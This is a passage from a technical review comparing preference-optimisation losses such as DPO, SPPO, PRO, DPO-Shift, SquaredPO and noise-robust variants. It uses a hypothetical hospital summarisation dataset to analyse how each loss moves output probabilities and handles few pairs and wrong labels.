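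Xiao and colleagues prove that the ideal version of their loss, which uses true rewards, bounds the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback. When they have only pairwise labels, they set the rewards to 1/2 and −1/2 and justify this choice by the results. These values have the same drawback for type B pairs as in SPPO. However, the general form of the loss accepts any reward for each output, so the team can again choose a different target for the clinician's summary.

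### PRO

Guo, Li and Chen's PRO compares labelled outputs with everything else the model could write. The total probability of those other texts is one minus the probability of the labelled outputs. PRO treats them as a single combined output, which adds almost no computation.

For one pair, the version for paired data reduces, apart from a constant factor, to

PRO loss = −log σ(a − b) + k × [T(a − c) + T(b − c)], where T(x) = −log σ(x) − log σ(−x)

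Here c is beta times the log-ratio of the combined output, and k sets the strength of the comparison. T is lowest at zero, so the two added terms treat each labelled output as tied with everything else. When the labelled outputs are long, the combined output has nearly all the probability before and after training, so c is practically zero. PRO then has a separate term for each output, although every term started as a comparison. With k = 1, the loss is lowest at a = 0.53 and b = −0.53, very close to SPPO's targets. With k = 0.1, it is lowest at a = 1.38 and b = −1.38.

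PRO's first step is in the same direction as DPO's because T is flat at zero. In the linear model, the preferred output's log-probability falls by 0.3 nats before it recovers. Guo, Li and Chen report that PRO raised the probability of preferred outputs for every type of feedback they tried.

They also trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with several betas and kept each method's best result on each benchmark.

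| | AlpacaEval 2 (length-corrected, per cent) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | IFEval (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.7 | 4.87 | 2.4 |
| DPO | 18.4 | 5.52 | 19.2 |
| KTO | 17.4 | 5.98 | 25.7 |
| NCA | 17.2 | 6.03 | 26.4 |
| PRO, paired data | 20.2 | 6.06 | 29.0 |
| PRO, single labels | 20.5 | 6.06 | 30.1 |

PRO can also protect a trusted but dispreferred output if the team adds a third text. The loss scores each output by how often it beats the others for the same prompt, and these scores average zero. In a type B pair alone, the clinician's summary has a negative score and loses probability. If the team adds the model's draft and ranks it last, the clinician's summary beats one text and loses to one, so its score is zero. At the optimum, the probability of an output with a score of zero changes by the same factor as that of every unlabelled text, which here is almost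 exactly 1. The clinician's summary would therefore keep almost the same probability, while the edited summary would become more likely and the draft less likely.

The regulariser may need more weight when bad examples greatly outnumber good ones. Guo, Li and Chen discarded 99 per cent of the desired outputs in their conversation data and kept all the undesired ones. With the betas that had worked best on the full data, PRO's win rate fell to 5.6 per cent and KTO's to 22.6 per cent, and both models repeated meaningless tokens. Raising beta tenfold and a hundredfold didn't solve the problem. Increasing the weight of PRO's regulariser from 2.5 to 17.5 raised its win rate to 57.2 per cent, slightly above its 53.4 per cent on the full data. Discarding 99 per cent of the undesired outputs instead did little harm to either method. Extra negative examples may therefore harm training when a team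 generates many faulty drafts for every clinician's summary.

### DPO with a penalty or a supervised term

An anchor term leaves DPO's comparison in place and adds a cost for lowering the preferred output. DPO-Positive, from the "Smaug" paper by Pal and colleagues (2024), puts this cost inside the comparison:

DPO-Positive loss = −log σ(a − b − lambda × max(0, −a))

The penalty is zero while the preferred output is at least as likely as under the reference model. Once it is less likely (a < 0), the loss pushes a up 1 + lambda times as hard as it pushes b down. In the linear model, any lambda above 0.5 returns the preferred output to its starting probability whenever it falls below. Its probability stays there, because above that point the loss is ordinary DPO, which pushes it down again.

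The penalty discourages a fall in a but doesn't rule one out. If lambda is 1, the loss is unchanged when a falls by 1 and b falls by 2. With a larger lambda, b has to fall further to offset the same fall in a. Lambda is the one extra setting the team would have to tune.

The penalty could also protect the clinician's summary in type B pairs if the team applied it to that summary instead of the preferred output. Lambda would have to exceed 1 to outweigh DPO's downward push on the summary. This changes the published loss, so the team would need to test it first.

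A more common anchor is a supervised term, which rewards the log-probability of the preferred output directly:

loss = −log σ(a − b) − lambda × (log-probability of the preferred output) / n

Dividing by the number of tokens n is usual but greatly weakens the term. With a lambda of 0.5, a beta of 0.1 and a 150-token summary, the term adds 0.033 to an upward push of 0.5. In the linear model, the preferred output still loses about 4 nats and starts to recover only when the gap has reached 2.6 and DPO's own push has faded. Without the division by n, the same lambda would add a push of 5, and the loss would behave much like supervised fine-tuning. In either case the supervised push never fades, so a model trained long enough on a few hundred pairs will memorise the preferred texts.

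Xiao and colleagues compared both anchors with DPO, using GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against the model as it was before preference training. CPO is a loss that uses no reference model and includes a supervised term.

| | TL;DR summaries | Helpful and harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2 | 69.3 |
| DPO-Positive | 73.0 | 68.8 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 69.4 | 65.3 |
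| CPO | 73.1 | 72.3 |
| Cal-DPO | 75.6 | 73.5 |

The supervised term scored below plain DPO on both datasets, so holding the preferred output in place doesn't necessarily improve what the model writes. The comparison comes from the Cal-DPO paper, so Cal-DPO may have been tuned better than the other methods, and the smaller differences may be noise.

### What a supervised term leaves unprotected

In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) used a dataset of 647 pairs about company filings, 549 of them for training. The dataset was only a few times larger than the hospital's. In most pairs, the preferred output was a detailed analysis and the dispreferred output was a shortened copy without the numbers and dates. The rest paired a correct call to a software tool with a call to the wrong tool. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, eight times with different random seeds.

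The loss was DPO on log-ratios per token, with a beta of 0.5 and a supervised term of weight 0.5. Because both parts were per token, the supervised term was much stronger than in the hospital calculation. At the first step, the upward push on the preferred output was three times the downward push on the dispreferred one. The log-probabilities of the preferred outputs stayed in place, changing by less than 0.1 nats per token on average. Those of the dispreferred outputs fell by about 14 nats per token, which accounted for over 96 per cent of the gap.

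Yuan then tested three tasks with exact answers. Accuracy at extracting details from a filing fell by 0.55 points, within the study's margin for no meaningful change. Accuracy at writing tool calls fell by 3.52 points. On the third task, where the model sorts a request into one of five categories and replies with only the label, accuracy fell by 30 points.

The preference pairs contained no examples of the sorting task, and their long analytical answers are very different from a bare label. Yuan doesn't claim to have found the cause, and the study didn't include a run without the supervised term, so the damage might have been greater without it. But the result shows that a model can keep its preferred outputs as likely as before and still lose an ability that the pairs don't cover. If the hospital's model also assigns billing codes, the team should test that separately, whatever loss it chooses.

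### DPO-Shift

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, reduce the weight of the dispreferred output instead of adding a term:

DPO-Shift loss = −log σ(a − f × b), with f between 0 and 1

The push against the dispreferred output is then f times the push in favour of the preferred one. Yang and colleagues prove that, if the two outputs' gradients have a positive inner product, one step makes the preferred output more likely than a DPO step would. The advantage is proportional to 1 − f. On UltraFeedback with Llama 3-8B, the inner product was positive for 71 per cent of pairs. However, the gap is usually smaller than under DPO, and the model ranks fewer pairs correctly as f decreases.

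The guarantee for DPO-Shift compares it with DPO, not with the reference model. In the linear model, the preferred output rises only if f is below 2/3. At f = 0.9 it still falls, reaching −0.8 when the gap is 4, compared with −1 under DPO. A team that has measured the gradients can calculate the threshold for its own pairs by dividing N_pref by S.

Yang and colleagues recommend values of f close to 1. With f at 0.95, the trained model's perplexity on preferred outputs not seen in training was 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so DPO-Shift predicted these outputs better, by about 1.4 nats per token. Scores on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, changed less. Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with an f of 0.9 and 6.12 with an f of 0.5. For Qwen 2-7B, no fixed f beat DPO's 6.88, but raising f gradually from 0.95 to 1 during training gave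 7.04.

Setting f above 1 is dangerous. At 1.05, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text. The team could instead set f to zero for type B pairs only. The loss would then raise the probability of the edited summary without pushing down that of the clinician's summary. Unlike a zero target in SPPO, though, it wouldn't pull the clinician's summary back up if other pairs lowered its probability.

### SquaredPO and the condition for resisting displacement

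In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. They replace it with a general penalty, the sum over outputs y of p_ref(y) × f(t), where t is the factor by which y's probability has changed. For the KL penalty, f(t) is t × log t. This f is unrelated to the weight in DPO-Shift.

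The DPO loss provably also solves a second problem, which penalises changes only in the labelled outputs. If some unlabelled output has a reward at least as high as the labelled ones, the best solution to this second problem reduces each labelled output's probability to at most a fraction t of its original value, where t is the point at which f is lowest. Such an unlabelled output is likely to exist when each prompt has only two labelled outputs. For DPO, t is 0.37, so even the preferred output must lose at least 63 per cent of its probability.

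A loss can avoid this forced fall only if f is lowest at a t of 1 or more. Pipano and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary, not that it is sufficient. They choose f(t) = (log t)² / 2, which is lowest at exactly 1, and obtain

SquaredPO loss = −log σ(a × e^(−a/beta) − b × e^(−b/beta))

For this choice, the paper's result still implies that the labelled outputs end no more likely than they began. The condition removes one cause of a drop in the preferred output's probability, but does not raise that probability.

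In their experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on TL;DR summaries for four epochs. The preferred outputs' probability fell under both losses, but much less under SquaredPO. Of the preferred outputs that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6 per cent kept becoming less likely in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.2 per cent under SquaredPO. The next table gives the percentage of comparisons won against the untrained model.

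| | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 epoch | 50.8 | 51.8 |
| After 2 epochs | 50.6 | 45.0 |
| After 4 epochs | 51.0 | 34.7 |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline but barely improved the model's summaries. Both losses used a beta of 0.01, at which DPO's gradient becomes small only when the log-ratios are about 500 nats apart, whereas SquaredPO's loss is close to zero once the dispreferred output has fallen by about 5 nats. Much of SquaredPO's stability, as well as its small improvement, may therefore come from stopping early. A fairer test would compare it with DPO at a larger beta or with IPO, whose target gap is also finite. Pipano and colleagues didn't tune the settings for SquaredPO, so it may be able to learn more than it did here.

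Some changes to DPO address a different problem and could make a fall in the preferred output's probability worse. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyPO for pairs in which the reference model assigns the dispreferred output a higher probability. DPO's push on such a pair fades once the gap has grown, even if the dispreferred output is still more probable. HyPO keeps pushing until their order reverses. In the hospital's first example, the clinician's summary starts 40 nats below the draft, so HyPO's push would begin at 0.98 instead of 0.5 and stay above 0.5 until the gap had grown by 40 nats. HyPO is still a gap-only loss, and in the linear model the log-probability of the clinician's summary would have fallen by 10 nats by then.

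### How the losses respond after both outputs have fallen

The table below compares the losses in two situations. The second column describes the preferred output's path in the linear model. The last two columns give the push on each output as a multiple of the same loss's initial push on the preferred output. They assume that the preferred output has already lost 20 nats and the dispreferred one 30.

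| | Preferred output in the linear model | Push on the preferred output | Push on the dispreferred output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | keeps falling | 0.5 up | 0.5 down |
| DPO with a supervised term (lambda 0.5, per token) | loses 4 nats, then rises | 0.6 up | 0.5 down |
| DPO-Shift (f = 0.9) | keeps falling | 0.7 up | 0.6 down |
| DPO-Positive (lambda = 1) | stays where it began | 2.9 up | 1.5 down |
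| SquaredPO | loses about 1 nat, then almost stops | 0 | 0 |
| KTO with z = 0, or APO-zero | loses 2 nats, then rises | 0.4 up | 0.2 down |
| NCA | loses 0.6 nats, then rises | 3.3 up | 0.1 down |
| PRO (k = 1) | loses 0.3 nats, then rises | 2.1 up | 1.3 up |
| SPPO and Cal-DPO | loses 0.2 nats, then rises | about 5 up | about 5 up |

NCA, PRO, SPPO, Cal-DPO and DPO-Positive all push strongly to raise the probability of a preferred output after it has fallen. KTO is also decoupled, but its upward push is weaker at that point than at the start of training, so decoupling alone doesn't ensure a strong correction. SquaredPO doesn't push the preferred output up at all in this situation, because the dispreferred output's probability has fallen further and the loss is already close to zero.

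The figures depend on beta and the two gradients, and no real model is linear. If the gradients are parallel, KTO, NCA, PRO, SPPO and Cal-DPO can't bring both outputs to their ideal values either.

### When the trusted output should not be held in place

All these losses assume that the preferred output is worth keeping. That assumption is wrong if a developer trusts a text because an expert wrote it, but the model already writes better ones.

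In 2024, Haoran Xu and colleagues used CPO to train a machine translation model. They compared the human translations in a standard dataset with translations by GPT-4 and by their own model, and automatic quality measures often rated the machine translations higher. For each sentence, they therefore used the highest-rated of the three translations as the preferred output and the lowest-rated as the dispreferred one, even when the lowest-rated was the human translation. Automatic measures may favour the style of machine translations, so a team that copies this method should have people check some of the rankings.

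A trusted text can also become outdated. If clinicians corrected last year's drafts and the hospital has since installed a better model, the corrected drafts may still contain awkward phrasing or omissions that the new model would avoid. A loss that keeps the probability of those drafts from falling would then make it harder for the new model to avoid these flaws.

The blind comparison described earlier can reveal this. If a clinician prefers the trusted summary to a fresh draft for only 10 of 30 records, the trusted summary's estimated win rate is 0.33, with a standard error of about 0.09. SPPO's target for that summary would be −0.17, a slight fall.

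If both members of a pair are worse than what the model writes, the label may still rank them correctly. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed APO-down for this case:

APO-down loss = σ(a) − σ(a − b)

The first term of APO-down lowers the probability of the preferred output, and the second keeps the dispreferred output below it. Their effects on the preferred output cancel at the start, but the first term's downward push becomes the stronger of the two as the gap grows. APO-down can't teach the model what a better answer looks like, so replacing the preferred text with one of the model's own good summaries is more useful if the team has the resources to do it.

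### Choosing a loss

| Condition | Suitable loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The trusted output is preferred and the label is reliable, as in type A | SPPO or Cal-DPO with a moderate beta, PRO, or NCA | Each pulls the output back up after a fall and has a finite target for it |
| The trusted output is dispreferred, as in type B | SPPO with a zero or positive target for it, or PRO with the model's draft as a third text | Ordinary labels would make the trusted output less likely |
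| The team has good and bad outputs but no pairs | KTO, or PRO's version for single labels | Neither needs pairs; if bad outputs dominate, PRO needs a stronger regulariser |
| The team wants to keep its DPO code and only prevent a fall | DPO-Positive | It acts only when the preferred output drops below its starting probability |
| The run is short and the gradient check predicts an early fall | DPO-Shift with f below N_pref / S, or a supervised term of sufficient weight | Both can change the direction of the first step |
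| Clinicians prefer the model's drafts to the trusted output | New pairs with better preferred outputs; otherwise APO-down | Holding the trusted output in place would preserve its faults |

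## What few pairs and wrong labels do to each loss

The hospital team's labels can contain random or systematic errors. A tired clinician may pick the worse of two summaries, or someone may swap two files. These random errors can affect any record, and a second judgement of the same pair would probably expose them. If the conjecture behind the type B pairs is false, the errors are systematic. They all favour the edited summary, and applying the rule again doesn't expose them because it gives the same label.

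### Random errors when each pair has many labels

Suppose that one output in a pair is always better, that many people label the pair, and that each of them is wrong with probability e. SPPO's target for the better output is then 1/2 for most labels and −1/2 for a share e of them. A squared error is smallest at the average, so the effective target is

(1 − e) × 1/2 − e × 1/2 = 1/2 − e

The same averaging reduces IPO's best gap from 1 to 1 − 2e. DPO's average loss is lowest at a gap of log((1 − e)/e), where σ(a − b) equals 1 − e.

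| Error rate | SPPO's target for the better output | IPO's best gap | DPO's best gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | unlimited |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With enough labels, random errors weaken the effect of all three losses but don't reverse it. They also keep DPO's gap finite, because the labellers' disagreement means the preference is less than certain.

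### Random errors with one label per pair

When a pair has only one label, there is no disagreement to average. Suppose the files in a type A pair are mixed up, so the model's draft is labeled as preferred to the clinician's summary, and the model fits this pair exactly. The table assumes a beta of 0.1.

| | Finite target | Decoupled | How far the draft gains on the clinician's summary | Clinician's summary |
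|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | no | no limit | level not fixed |
| IPO | yes | no | 10 nats | level not fixed |
| KTO (simplified) | no | yes | no limit | falls without limit |
| SPPO | yes | yes | 10 nats | loses 5 nats |

The finite target limits how far a wrong label can drive the two outputs apart, and IPO does this without decoupling. Decoupling fixes the level of each output, but this doesn't help if the level has no limit, as in KTO. Only a finite target combined with decoupling guarantees that the clinician's summary loses no more than 5 nats. SPPO still trains the model in the wrong direction when the label is wrong, and the limit is useful only with a moderate beta.

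In practice a model fits all the pairs jointly. Suppose it could learn only one gap, shared by all pairs, such as a general preference for the clinicians' style over the drafts'. Then 200 pairs with one label each would act like 200 labels for one pair, and the gap would settle at the values in the first table. With an error rate of 0.1, about 20 of the 200 labels would be wrong, give or take 4.

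A real model lies somewhere between these extremes, and longer training moves it towards memorising each pair. At DPO's shared gap of 2.20, each wrong label pushes with a force of 0.9 and each correct one with 0.1, so the 20 wrong labels together push as hard as the 180 correct ones. IPO and SPPO reach the same balance at their own averages. The wrongly labelled pairs have the most loss left to remove, so if the model can tell individual records apart, further training will fit those pairs in particular. This is a reason to keep the run short, although SPPO also needs enough steps to recover from its initial dip.

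Experiments with larger datasets suggest that DPO tolerates a few random label errors but not many. *TUR-DPO* (2026), which introduces a method that gives uncertain pairs less weight, also reports results for ordinary DPO with randomly flipped labels. DPO's win rate on GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 58.7 per cent with clean labels to 56.2 with 10 per cent flipped, 47.6 with 20 per cent and 42.1 with 30 per cent.

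### Correcting DPO for a known error rate

*PORT* (2026) sorts the methods for noisy preference labels into three groups, which smooth the labels, filter the pairs or reweight them. The best-known smoothing method is conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023. It averages the DPO loss for the given label and the loss for the reversed label, with weights of 1 − e and e. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, showed that this average is biased, meaning that it doesn't equal the loss on clean labels. Their own version, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it and divides the result by 1 − 2e. For a single pair, the two losses simplify to

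cDPO loss = −log σ(a − b) + e × (a − b)

rDPO loss = −log σ(a − b) − e/(1 − 2e) × (a − b)

The extra terms have opposite signs. cDPO weakens the push on every pair and stops widening the gap at log((1 − e)/e), even when the pair has only one label. rDPO strengthens the push on every pair, including the wrongly labelled ones, and the push never fades to zero. At an error rate of 0.3, it starts at 1.25 instead of DPO's 0.5 and never drops below 0.75. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues accept this because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so the stronger pushes go in the right direction on average.

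That argument depends on averaging over many pairs. If a model memorises 200 pairs, rDPO pushes each wrongly labelled pair further in the wrong direction than DPO would. Neither correction sets the levels of a and b, so the clinician's summary can still lose probability along with the draft.

Both approaches also work for squared losses. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that their correction can be applied to IPO, and the same algebra gives these targets for the output labelled as preferred in SPPO:

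| Error rate | Uncorrected | Smoothed, as in cDPO | Unbiased, as in rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.25 |

The dispreferred output's target is the negative of the preferred output's target. If a clinician's summary is wrongly labeled as dispreferred, smoothing at a rate of 0.3 reduces the intended drop in its log-probability from 5 nats to 2, while the unbiased correction increases it to 12.5. Smoothing is therefore the better choice for a team that mainly wants to protect individual texts from wrong labels.

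Both corrections require the error rate in advance. They also assume that it is below one half and the same for every pair, and that errors don't depend on what the outputs contain. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues treat the rate as known in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice, which is difficult with 200 pairs. The hospital team could instead have two clinicians judge the same 50 pairs independently. If each errs at rate e, they will disagree on a fraction 2e(1 − e) of the pairs. Nine disagreements, or 18 per cent, would imply an error rate of about 10 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 7 to 14 per cent.

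Even a perfect correction can't restore the information lost to wrong labels. In theory, for a simplified class of models, rDPO with a label error rate e needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. By this measure, 200 pairs are equivalent to 128 clean ones at an error rate of 0.1, 32 at 0.3 and 8 at 0.4.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses by training GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. They had 10,000 training pairs, labelled by a sentiment classifier, and flipped 40 per cent of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the same classifier gave these average scores:

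| | Average score |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

The conditions suited rDPO. The researchers had flipped the labels themselves, so they knew the error rate. The model saw each pair less than twice on average, so it had little chance to memorise mistakes. Each review could appear in up to three pairs. cDPO and IPO limit the damage from a wrong label by learning less from every label. At an error rate of 0.4, IPO's average gap shrinks to a fifth of its value with clean labels.

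Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also used real conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, where the true error rate is unknown. They tried error rates from 0.1 to 0.4 for rDPO, and 0.1 worked best. With Llama-2-7B, the improvement in win rate over the supervised model was 45.8 per cent for DPO, 39.2 per cent for cDPO and 51.2 per cent for rDPO.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends rDPO if the label error rate is known and IPO if it isn't, because a wrong label has bounded influence on a squared loss with a target. The influence on the final gap is bounded, but IPO's push grows without limit as a pair's gap moves away from its target, whereas DPO's can at most double from its starting value. In the film review test, IPO did worse than uncorrected DPO. The case for IPO is stronger when the team has few pairs and expects the model to fit them closely, since the final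 gap then matters more.

### When the errors all point one way

Suppose that 100 of the hospital's pairs are of type B, and that doctors would prefer the edited summary in only 30 of them. The average SPPO target for the edited summaries should then be −0.2, but the team's rule sets it to 0.5. At a beta of 0.1, the target is 7 nats too high and has the wrong sign.

Adding pairs doesn't reduce the error from the false conjecture, which stays at 0.7 however many the team builds. If 10 per cent of the labels were instead wrong at random, the average target over 100 pairs would be 0.4 ± 0.03, and the uncertainty would shrink as the dataset grew. Repeating the labelling doesn't expose the conjecture's error, because two people who apply the same rule always agree. The disagreement test would therefore estimate an error rate of zero.

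The corrections for random noise don't help because the true error rate here is 0.7, and smoothing with any rate below one half only weakens the push towards the edited version. If the team knew the true rate, it could reverse the labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) makes a similar criticism of most methods for noisy labels, which change how much a pair counts but don't handle labels that should be reversed or treated as ties.

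A systematic error is also easier for the model to learn than a random one. The model has to memorise something about a particular record to fit a randomly mislabelled pair, but it only has to learn to hedge to fit the type B pairs, and it will then hedge in summaries of new records too. It would still have excellent accuracy on held-out pairs labelled by the same rule, so the team could think the training had worked.

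Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared the two kinds of error. They trained Pythia-2.8B on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and flipped labels either at random or according to length, so that the wrong labels favoured shorter answers. The losses they tested included Dr. DPO and their own method, GAPO. Dr. DPO, introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), changes how much each pair counts to make DPO resistant to flipped labels. GAPO makes a small change to the model's parameters that reduces the average gap in a batch, and gives less weight to the pairs whose gaps shrink most. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

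| | No flips | 20% random | 20% by length | 40% random | 40% by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 57.0 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 49.2 | 58.8 | 44.9 |
| GAPO | 66.8 | 64.9 | 58.3 | 59.8 | 52.0 |

Flipping labels by length harmed every method more than flipping the same number at random. Dr. DPO beat DPO when the errors were random, but did worse than DPO, and worse than guessing, when 20 per cent or more of the labels were flipped by length. This is probably because Dr. DPO discounts pairs that don't fit the general pattern, so it discounts correct labels once the wrong ones have set that pattern. Small differences in the table may be noise, since DPO scored lower with 10 per cent of labels flipped by length (51.7) than with 20 per cent.

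GAPO performed best, but it can't reliably identify wrong labels. When 20 per cent of labels were flipped at random, 30.1 per cent of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs were wrong by the end of the first epoch. At that rate, the 40 lowest-weighted pairs in a set of 200 would have about 12 wrong labels and 28 correct ones.

These losses are all gap-only, as are DPO and *TUR-DPO* in the GSM8K test, so the results don't show whether separate targets help against wrong labels. The arithmetic suggests that separate targets limit the damage a wrong label does to a particular text but can't be used to detect that the label is wrong.

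### Capping the target or testing the conjecture

A team that doubts its conjecture can lower the edited summary's target, for instance from 0.5 to 0.2. It can also ask clinicians to compare the edited and original versions of some records without knowing which is which. The next table gives the edited summary's target in two possible cases, in nats at a beta of 0.1. The last row shows the estimate that 20 judged pairs would give on average, with its standard error.

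| | Doctors prefer the edited version in 80% of records | Doctors prefer it in 30% of records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct target | +3 | −2 |
| Hard label | +5 | +5 |
| Capped target | +2 | +2 |
| Estimate from 20 judged pairs | +3 ± 0.9 | −2 ± 1.0 |

The cap reduces the harm if the conjecture is false and the benefit if it is true, but the target remains positive in both cases. The judged pairs can change its sign. If the team keeps the conjecture only when clinicians choose the edited version in at least 12 of 20 pairs, it will decide wrongly about 1 per cent of the time, whether the conjecture is true or false. Even with 10 judged pairs and a threshold of 6, it would decide wrongly less than 5 per cent of the time.

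Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, estimate that an expert comparison takes 5 to 10 minutes, so 20 comparisons would take 100 to 200 minutes. That is little work compared with building 100 pairs on a false assumption. The comparisons may also show where the conjecture fails. If clinicians prefer stated uncertainty when a scan is inconclusive but not when a test has confirmed the diagnosis, the team can drop the pairs with confirmed diagnoses.

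If doctors are nearly evenly divided, 20 comparisons are too few to show which summary most of them prefer. A result of 12 out of 20 gives a target of 1 ± 1.1 nats. The correct target is close to zero when doctors are this divided, so a small cap is reasonable. Whatever the result, the team can protect the clinician's summary with a tie target.

DPO has no target to cap, but *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) accounts for doubt about a pair by giving it its own beta. Language models rate the size of the difference between the outputs and their own confidence that the label is right. The product of the two ratings sets beta, from 0.03 for the weakest pairs to 0.3 for the strongest. On UltraFeedback, with about 60,000 pairs, this gave a higher length-corrected AlpacaEval score than DPO with a tuned beta on two of four models.

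In a long DPO run on a few hundred pairs, giving doubtful pairs a smaller beta may not protect against wrong labels as intended. At the start, a doubtful pair with a beta of 0.03 pushes its log-ratios apart a tenth as hard as a confident pair with a beta of 0.3, but its push takes ten times as large a difference to fade. Once the log-ratios in both pairs are 20 nats apart, the doubtful pair pushes about 14 times as hard as the confident one. A smaller beta only slows DPO's learning of a doubtful label, whereas a lower target in SPPO also makes that learning stop sooner.

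### Experiments with few pairs

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, used pairs like the hospital's type A. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. The preferred output was Shakespeare's continuation, and the dispreferred output was the model's. They measured quality by chrF, which scores the overlap of short character sequences with the original text from 0 to 100.

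| Pairs | Source of the pairs | Best chrF | Gain over supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | The same sonnets as in supervised fine-tuning | 41.94 | +0.19 |
| 65 | Sonnets left out of supervised fine-tuning | 41.74 | +0.28 |
| 325 | The same 65 prompts, with up to five model continuations each | 41.46 | 0 |

These gains are no larger than the variation between random seeds when the same model generates text (standard deviation 0.28). They are also the best results from eight epochs, measured on only 12 poems. The run with 65 pairs used half of the sonnets for supervised fine-tuning and the other half for DPO, and scored 41.74. Supervised fine-tuning on all the sonnets scored 41.75. The pairs therefore seem to have added no more than the preferred texts alone would have.

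The run with 325 pairs never improved on its starting point. Feng and Yang attribute this to repeated training on a narrow set of prompts. For the hospital, pairing each clinician's summary with five drafts is therefore a poor substitute for summaries of more records. The experiment is limited evidence about DPO because it used GPT-2, which is very small, and the loss printed in their paper omits the reference model. The speech recognition experiment by Guo and colleagues favoured DPO.

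Lee and colleagues studied few pairs and wrong labels together. Their method, semi-supervised preference optimisation (SSPO), is unrelated to SPPO despite the similar name. It uses the pairs to learn a score threshold between preferred and dispreferred outputs, then applies that threshold to label a large collection of unpaired outputs as good or bad. Training starts with the pairs and gradually shifts towards the unpaired outputs.

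In a toy test, each prompt was a list of ten random words, and the shortest word was preferred to the longest. Lee and colleagues used 10, 50 or 100 pairs, plus 1,000 unpaired examples for SSPO. They trained GPT-2-small as a reward model, and the table gives the share of word pairs it ranked correctly. The test did not measure what a language model would write or whether the preferred output became less likely.

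| Labels flipped | DPO, 10 pairs | DPO, 50 pairs | DPO, 100 pairs | SSPO, 10 pairs | SSPO, 50 pairs | SSPO, 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.743 | 0.777 | 0.846 | 0.841 | 0.879 | 0.960 |
| 10% | 0.695 | 0.742 | 0.783 | 0.840 | 0.812 | 0.931 |
| 30% | 0.673 | 0.665 | 0.682 | 0.698 | 0.739 | 0.733 |
| 50% | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.656 | 0.563 |

With 30 per cent of the labels flipped, 100 pairs helped DPO less than 10 clean pairs did. With 10 per cent flipped, 100 pairs helped about as much as 50 clean ones. Both results are slightly worse than theory predicts, which is the equivalent of 16 clean pairs at 30 per cent and 64 at 10 per cent. A small project can therefore gain more from checking its labels than from collecting more pairs.

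In the bottom row, half the labels are wrong, so they carry no information about which word is better. SSPO's score of 0.757 with 10 pairs must therefore come from something else, such as chance, the model's initial bias or the data used to choose the best checkpoint, and the row is not evidence of robustness.

SSPO could use a hospital's archive of unpaired summaries, but its threshold might label some of the clinicians' summaries as bad, and training would then lower their probability. For texts the team already trusts, it would be safer to label them as good without applying the threshold.

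Lee and colleagues also compared DPO with KTO on small sets of real preference pairs, without adding errors. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval scores, in per cent, for models based on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The pair counts include pairs set aside for validation.

| | Pairs | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, KTO | Llama, DPO | Llama, KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 125 | 15.0 | 15.7 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
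| General | 611 | 17.0 | 16.4 | 12.1 | 14.4 |
| Medical | 1,093 | 8.7 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

KTO did better in four of the six comparisons and DPO in two, mostly by small margins. On the medical data with Mistral, the order depended on the length correction. Without it, KTO's win rate was 9.8 per cent and DPO's was 4.8. So decoupling gave no consistent advantage when pairs were few. But KTO has no finite target, so these comparisons don't test the combination of decoupling and a finite target that limits the effect of a wrong label in SPPO.

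## What direct comparisons of the two kinds of loss show

Direct comparisons of gap-only and decoupled losses have produced conflicting results. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the source of the pairs, the number of training rounds and how carefully the experimenters tuned each loss.

### SPPO against repeated DPO and IPO

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for three rounds with each loss, using a fresh third of the 60,000 prompts in each round. They used PairRM to choose each pair from five of the current model's outputs, and to judge held-out answers when tuning each loss. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 scores in per cent. Before training, the model scored 17.1 and its answers averaged 1,676 characters.

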